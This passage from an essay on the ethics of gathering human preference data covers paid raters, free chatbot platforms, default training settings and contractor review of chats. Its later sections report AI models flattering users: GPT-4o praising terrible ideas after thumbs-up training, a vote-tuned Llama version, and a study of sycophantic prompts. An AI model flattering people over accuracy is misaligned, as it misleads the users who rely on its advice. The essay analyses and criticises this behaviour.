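Scale defends its work as flexible, and Tech Policy Press quotes it as saying that contributors "choose when and how much they work". Le Bonniec disputes this because raters can work only when the platform has tasks for them. A right to refuse monitoring is also less useful if most available tasks require monitoring.

Popular AI reports that a worker who refuses screen monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on monitored projects. Suppose Inês earns €500 a month there, €400 of it from monitored projects. She can refuse and look for other work if she has plenty of translation clients, but if the €400 pays half her rent, she will share her screen however much she dislikes it.

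Ordinary employees face the same pressure. A bank clerk who objects to cameras behind the counter will probably have to find another job, but few people think the bank wrongs her by filming. If every condition of a job made consent invalid, nobody could consent to work. On Millum and Garnett's account, Inês's consent can also be valid even if she badly needs the money, because she understands the choice and Scale has not threatened to withhold anything it already owes her.

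But the bank's cameras are acceptable mainly because the job needs them, and the clerk's consent adds little. By the same test, some of Outlier's practices are easier to justify than others. A face check at sign-up is plausibly related to the work, and a screenshot may be too if the project is confidential. A daily face check would need a better explanation. Sending data to TikTok would also need one, which Scale has not given. Scale could make any tracking the work doesn't need optional and still collect the same ratings.

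Workers can seldom negotiate monitoring away, so employers and regulators have to ask whether it is necessary. The pressure on workers is often greater outside Europe. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes a workforce concentrated in countries with high youth unemployment and weak legal protection. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, mentions a platform used by Google that required workers to give up their right to take legal action together. Such a clause has little effect on a worker when she signs up, but it could deprive her of the only affordable way to object to the rest of the contract.

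### What raters cannot agree to for users

Suppose all these problems disappear, so that Inês earns a good wage, nobody watches her more than necessary, and she knows exactly what product she is improving. She prefers answer A because she likes its warmth, and so do thousands of other raters. The model learns to encourage people, and it encourages a man in Leeds to lend his brother money he can't afford to lose.

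Inês had the right to sell her opinion of answer A, but she couldn't give the developer a right to decide how the man in Leeds should receive advice, because she didn't have that right herself. Her consent settles only whether the developer may use her label, not whether it may use the label to shape how a model speaks to strangers.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on participants' preferences flattered and agreed with people more, did more to build a personal relationship with them, and wrote longer answers. Participants rewarded these traits in their ratings, which would strengthen the traits further in the next round of training. The ratings recorded how people felt after a few minutes of conversation. The researchers warn that the same traits may be bad for people who use a model for years, but the experiment didn't measure this.

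A developer can reply that no product needs its users to vote on it beforehand. A restaurant doesn't ask next year's customers to approve its recipes. Volunteers in a drug trial consent only for themselves, and each later patient decides whether to take the drug. Similarly, the man in Leeds can ignore the model's advice, ask it to be more critical or use a competitor. A vote might not help him anyway, since a majority of users could easily vote for flattery.

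The reply is right that legitimacy does not require a vote, but it works less well as a complete defence because patients and diners have safeguards that chatbot users may lack. A regulator examines the evidence on a drug before patients can buy it, and a diner can taste that a soup is too salty. The man in Leeds sees only the encouraging answer and doesn't know that raters' tastes made the model less likely to give him answer B. If competing developers train on similar raters' choices, switching chatbots won't help him notice the problem.

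Some of the people affected don't choose a model, so they can't switch to a competitor. The brother gets a loan because of advice he never saw. A pupil uses whichever chatbot her school has bought, and a woman who applies for housing may deal with an official who relies on one. Whatever Inês earned, the developer has to justify the model by testing whether it misleads or harms people, publishing what it trained the model to favour, and giving people somewhere to complain.

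### Whose preferences the data contain

Raters can't consent for users, and early training data offered little assurance that the two groups were even similar. OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model's behavior depended partly on who did the work.

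In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared several language models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. They found that training on human feedback had moved some models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. The raters' own politics may not be the cause, because developers also give raters instructions. When a rater follows detailed instructions, her choices reflect the company's preferences more than her own, so the company has even less reason to present the result as what people want.

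PRISM's participants were more diverse, as intended, but still far from representative of the world's population. About 42% were born in the United States or Britain, 65% described themselves as white, and roughly 59% had a university degree. More than half the world's people live in Asia outside the Middle East, but only 60 of the 1,500 participants came from there, and the second experiment included three people born in India and one born in China. Everyone took part in English. A newer dataset, Community Alignment, clearly improves on this for five countries, with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples.

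Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that Reddit users reward informal answers, while PRISM participants mark them down. A developer's choice of whose ratings to use therefore partly determines how informal its model will be.

In PRISM-X, participants liked the model trained on everybody's pooled ratings almost as much as the one fitted to each person's own ratings, and they preferred both to the generic model. This result supports developers who train a single model for everyone. People with very different backgrounds may want much the same things from a chatbot most of the time. But the people who judged the pooled model had also helped to train it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people PRISM largely missed, such as a farmer in Bihar who speaks no English, would like it.

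A developer would learn only what people like, even from a perfect sample. If a company surveyed 10,000 representative users and 73% wanted encouragement, it would have good evidence of demand but no permission from the other 27%. It could serve them better by letting each user choose how critical the model should be. PRISM-X participants seem to favour that approach, since in the survey they viewed models that use people's stated preferences more favourably than models that infer preferences from demographics or past chats.

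## Chatbot users who give chats and votes for free access

Scale AI pays its raters in money, but many people make the same kind of judgments in return for free use of a chatbot. This payment in kind, a service or access that someone gets in exchange for data, can be worth more than a pizza or 50 cents. In 2023, for example, most people who wanted OpenAI's GPT-4 paid $20 a month for it. But a user may not realise she is giving anything in exchange, because she came for the chatbot and no money changes hands.

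### A free chatbot whose users agreed to publication

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) put two free chatbots online in April 2023, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Over nearly thirteen months they gathered the 1,039,785 conversations they later published, which came from 204,736 internet addresses.

Users had to agree twice before they could start chatting. On the first screen, the researchers explained that they might collect everything users typed, the chatbot's answers and technical details of each device. They might use this material for research, service improvement and product development, publish it or share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. A second window showed a single sentence: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared."

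This is better than most consent procedures online. The researchers put the most surprising use of the data in one short sentence that users couldn't avoid seeing. Svirsky's experiment suggests that notices like this work much better than ones people can skip.

People were less likely to foresee what strangers could learn by combining their conversations. Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each internet address with a code. They write that nobody can feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, but acknowledge that researchers could use the codes to link conversations from the same person. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public tool in which clicking on a code shows the conversations that share it.

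Suppose the woman with the chatbot had used this service to improve a job application one week and to ask about leaving her husband the next. An acquaintance who recognised her career in the application could click the code and might find the conversation about her marriage. Linking conversations this way often fails, because a household can share an address and addresses change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses a larger version of the dataset, therefore treats its results about individual users with caution. That version has an open licence, so the woman couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

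The offer also mattered more to some people than to others. About 30% of the addresses were in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), literary scholars' study of stories people write with chatbots, suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT. They would have lost more by refusing than an American with a credit card. Still, going without a chatbot is hardly an unacceptable alternative in Millum and Garnett's sense, and the researchers didn't owe anyone free access.

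*Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that free access in return for data may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. Users didn't need an account, which may have made them feel anonymous. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's filter flagged was sexual. People typed some very private things into the chatbot after agreeing that strangers could read them. They may have trusted the anonymity, or forgotten the agreement after many conversations.

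### Votes on unnamed models

Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a university project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company. In its "Battle" mode, two unnamed models answer a user's request, and the site reveals their names after she votes for the answer she prefers. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking using the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models.

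Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*. Some of the models people vote on are unreleased versions with codenames, so the votes can influence which version a developer releases. Arena also shares conversations with developers and publishes some for research. One public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations came partly from Arena and partly from a demo of another chatbot.

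WildChat's users had to click twice to agree, but under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), people agree just by browsing the website. They give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable licence to their content. Arena may pass that content on, earn revenue from it and use it in marketing. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Arena plainly warns people not to submit anything they would not want shared publicly, but the warning is deep in a long document.

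Users can chat without voting, but Arena collects their requests for research whether or not they vote. The privacy policy lists choices for all users, such as refusing marketing emails, but keeping chats out of research is not among them. Users in Europe have a right to object because Arena's main legal basis for processing their data is its legitimate interests.

Arena tells users to review the terms of the AI companies whose models they use, and treats using a model as an instruction to send that company their data. But in battle mode, users can't review those terms beforehand, because Arena hides the companies' names until after the vote. Arena has a good reason to hide the names, since a famous brand could sway the vote. It could still list every company that might receive a chat and let users exclude some of them, as Verb does with buyers.

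Arena's assurances about privacy have also changed. In an older set of answers, LMArena told users, "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." But a conversation about a user's marriage, for example, is personal information. Arena now says that it de-identifies whatever it shares, while its privacy policy allows it to publish data "including personal information". A user who read that assurance but not the policy would underestimate what she was permitting.

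The terms forbid users to include medical or financial details, or to post about an identifiable person without that person's permission. If the woman pastes in a message about her sister's debts, she has broken the rules, which may protect Arena from a complaint but doesn't protect her sister.

Arena also bans "paying or accepting any compensation in exchange for votes" to stop people from rigging the ranking. As a side effect, users have no financial reason to rush through votes without reading the answers.

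### Yupp's credits

Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, showed users answers from several models and rewarded them with credits for choosing one and explaining why (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025). Users could spend the credits on more chats or exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Yupp offered more credits for better feedback.

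Make Tech Easier, a website that tested Yupp, found that each piece of feedback earned a scratch card with a hidden number of credits. A private chat, the default, cost about 100 credits, while a public one, which other users could see, cost half as much. Yupp thus priced publication separately and let people refuse it without losing the service, which neither WildChat nor Arena did.

But "private" meant only that other users couldn't see the chat. Yupp said in the fine print that it might share chats with "third-party AI model providers". It had to send a question to a model's developer to get an answer, but a user who saw a padlock beside her question could have thought that the chat was more private than it was.

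Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than a year after its launch. Infinity Compliance quotes Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, who blamed a shift from chatbots to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. Yupp had signed up more than 1.3 million users and had several AI labs as paying customers. Nico writes in *Paid to use AI*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, that Yupp was collecting millions of preferences a month, but that labs increasingly wanted judgments from specialists.

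This is useful evidence about the price of ordinary people's votes. Posner and Weyl blame low payments on weak bargaining power, but Yupp couldn't build a lasting business on the votes, so a union of its users would have had little to demand a share of.

Users had until 15 April to download their data, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. Downloading gave them a copy of their chats but couldn't retrieve anything Yupp had already passed to its customers.

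| | WildChat | Arena | Yupp |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users learned about the data use | Two screens before the first chat, one of them only about publication and sharing | Terms that apply to anyone who browses, a privacy policy and an FAQ | A price for public and private chats, and fine print about model providers |
| What they got | Free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Free use of many models, some unreleased | Credits for more chats, which some could exchange for money |
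| What they could refuse and still chat | Nothing | Voting | Voting, and showing chats to other users |
| Size | 1.04 million conversations | A million conversations in one public dataset | 1.3 million users |
| Who uses the data | Anyone who downloads it | AI developers and researchers | AI labs that paid |

*Three exchanges of chats or votes for access.*

### Training that starts switched on

Most people use ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and few of them think they are supplying data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports the study's main result, that leading companies train on their users' conversations.

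In late 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Google used adults' Gemini chats unless they turned off the setting that saved their activity. It also said that once a human reviewer had read a chat, it could keep that chat for up to three years, even if the user deleted her history. Anthropic began training on ordinary Claude chats by default that year, unless users opted out. The window announcing the change to existing users had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on. All three companies generally treated business accounts differently.

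The blog Key Discussions quotes a warning from OpenAI that the company may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. A user who has switched training off can therefore permit it for that conversation when she means only to compliment an answer.

Someone who leaves a switch on may have consented by doing nothing, since silence can sometimes be consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts if people know that they are being asked and what their silence will mean, have time and an easy way to object, and won't suffer badly for objecting. When a committee chair asks whether anyone minds moving the meeting to Tuesday, the members who say nothing have agreed, except for any who were asleep and didn't know they were being asked.

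Like the sleeping member, many chatbot users don't know they can object, so their silence isn't consent. Suppose 95 of every 100 users leave training on, but only 40 of those 95 know they can turn it off. The company has the tacit consent of at most 40, and it can't tell which 40. European law avoids this uncertainty by not counting silence as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't produce valid consent, and AI companies usually justify training in Europe by their legitimate interests rather than users' consent.

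OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many people opt out. A comparable change on phones suggests that the number would reflect the default more than users' wishes. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps. Most people refused, although only a minority had switched off advertising tracking when it was on by default.

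The companies can reasonably defend training on chats without relying on consent. Training on real conversations makes chatbots more useful, including for people who pay nothing, and one person's chats add very little risk if the company removes identifying details. A clear notice and an easy way to opt out might be enough to make the practice legitimate. But a company that defends training this way should say so, and not describe people who never changed the default setting as having chosen to contribute. It could find out what users want by asking each new user to choose yes or no, with neither preselected.

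### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Even people who know that a company trains on their chats may think only software reads them. In September, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Their work includes making ChatGPT less flattering and stopping it from presenting itself as human.

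The contractors don't see usernames, but above some conversations they see a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where she may live. The summary combines the kind of facts that Luka said it separated by shuffling snippets. A few such facts could identify someone like Carla.

OpenAI told 404 Media that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a chat, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. When Cox asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer. It pointed to a help page after Cox's article appeared, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Constantin also reports that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, and that Anthropic uses human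 reviewers for users who switch the relevant setting on. The description of Anthropic is a little generous, since the setting was already on when many users first saw it.

Some users asked ChatGPT to keep what they had written to itself, so they clearly didn't expect a human to read it. Someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. A help page that users have to look for does little to correct that assumption. It resembles the button in Svirsky's experiment, but his participants knew what they would find by clicking.

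European law may require more. In September 2025, in a case between two EU bodies, the Court of Justice held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. As Constantin points out, OpenAI therefore can't excuse a missing notice by showing that its contractors don't know who wrote a chat. The ruling doesn't settle whether the help page is an adequate notice.

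Human review has benefits, and banning it would make ChatGPT worse at detecting when it flatters a vulnerable person. OpenAI could keep most of those benefits and be far more open by adding one sentence beside the training switch: "People we hire may read your chats, without your name."

### What a quick vote measures

If a company fixes these problems, so that every user knows who reads her chats and freely agrees to let the company train on her votes, then it may use those votes. They could still be poor evidence of what she wants.

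In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. On 2 May, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It thought this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, though other changes may have contributed. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because people in small trials seemed to like it.

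The users who clicked thumbs up did so voluntarily and had presumably liked those answers. Together, their clicks helped produce a model that many users found absurd. A person can enjoy being told once that her business plan is brilliant and still not want an adviser who says this about every plan.

Arena had a similar problem in the same month. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and voters ranked it second. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Most of the difference presumably came from the chatty style, since Meta had presented the two as versions of one model.

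*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares approval with accuracy more directly. The researchers tested four versions of the same language model that differed only in their instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly flattering one criticised gently, a strongly flattering one put agreement ahead of accuracy, and a baseline had no special instructions. They first tested how accurate each version stayed when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

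Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, respondents mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. This gap between what people say they want and how they respond to it resembles the privacy paradox.

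The experiment doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. Participants weren't discussing the questions on which the objective version had proved more accurate, so they had little chance to notice its main advantage. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, and it is sensible to mark down an assistant that is ruder and no more helpful with the task. The flattering versions scored no better than the baseline, so developers apparently can't keep raising approval by adding more flattery. However, the baseline was already quite agreeable, so people may not have wanted any more.

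The results do show why a company shouldn't treat ratings as a measure of everything users care about. Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Imagine that 70% of users prefer a flattering answer ten seconds after reading it, but only 40% would still prefer it after checking the facts. With n votes, the typical random error in the first figure is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n).

The sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 votes and less than 0.05 for a million. With a million votes, the company would therefore know almost exactly how many people like the answer after ten seconds. The extra votes would not reduce the 30-point gap between that figure and their considered view.

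### Slower ways to ask

Some distortions can be corrected after people vote. Arena can adjust its rankings for style by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A − γ × d)),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, d is how much longer A is than B, and γ is how strongly length attracts votes. Suppose the answers are equally good, A is 300 words longer and γ is 0.2 per hundred words. Voters will choose A about 65% of the time, and the formula attributes this to length and not to quality. The adjustment works for things that software can count, such as words and headings. Flattery is harder to count. And if people prefer longer answers because they really are more useful, the correction takes away credit that a model deserved.

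A company could also ask users for their opinion later. The man in Leeds who lent money to his brother may have given the encouraging answer a thumbs up that evening. Three months later, he knows whether his brother has paid anything back, and could say whether he would want the same advice again. Many people wouldn't reply, and those with a grievance might reply more often. The company would also have to keep his conversation and a record of whose it was, so it should ask him for separate permission. It wouldn't need to ask everyone for a follow-up, because a thousand considered replies from a representative group would be better evidence of what people want than a million immediate ratings.

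For factual questions, raters could see an independent fact-check of both answers before they vote. They might still choose the friendlier answer, but they would know whether it was less accurate. The fact-checkers could influence the vote, so they would have to apply the same rules to both answers.

Reflection is still fallible. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants blunt criticism may stop using a blunt chatbot within a week, which is also evidence of what she wants. She may have been describing the person she would like to be. A developer could let her try a blunt version and a gentle one for a month each, then ask which she wants to keep. Her answer would draw on both experience and reflection, and unlike a click made in ten seconds, it would take into account the effects of the advice as well as its tone.

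The contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily already judge more slowly than most users do, because they have to work out what a person wants before they rate an answer. But they follow OpenAI's instructions, so their ratings partly reflect OpenAI's idea of a good answer. To judge carefully, they also have to read what people wrote in private. Volunteers like those in PRISM-X could supply conversations knowing that others would read them, though they would probably leave out their most painful problems, where flattery can do the most harm. For conversations about those problems, OpenAI could ask the user afterward whether a reviewer may read them, and accept that many people will say no.
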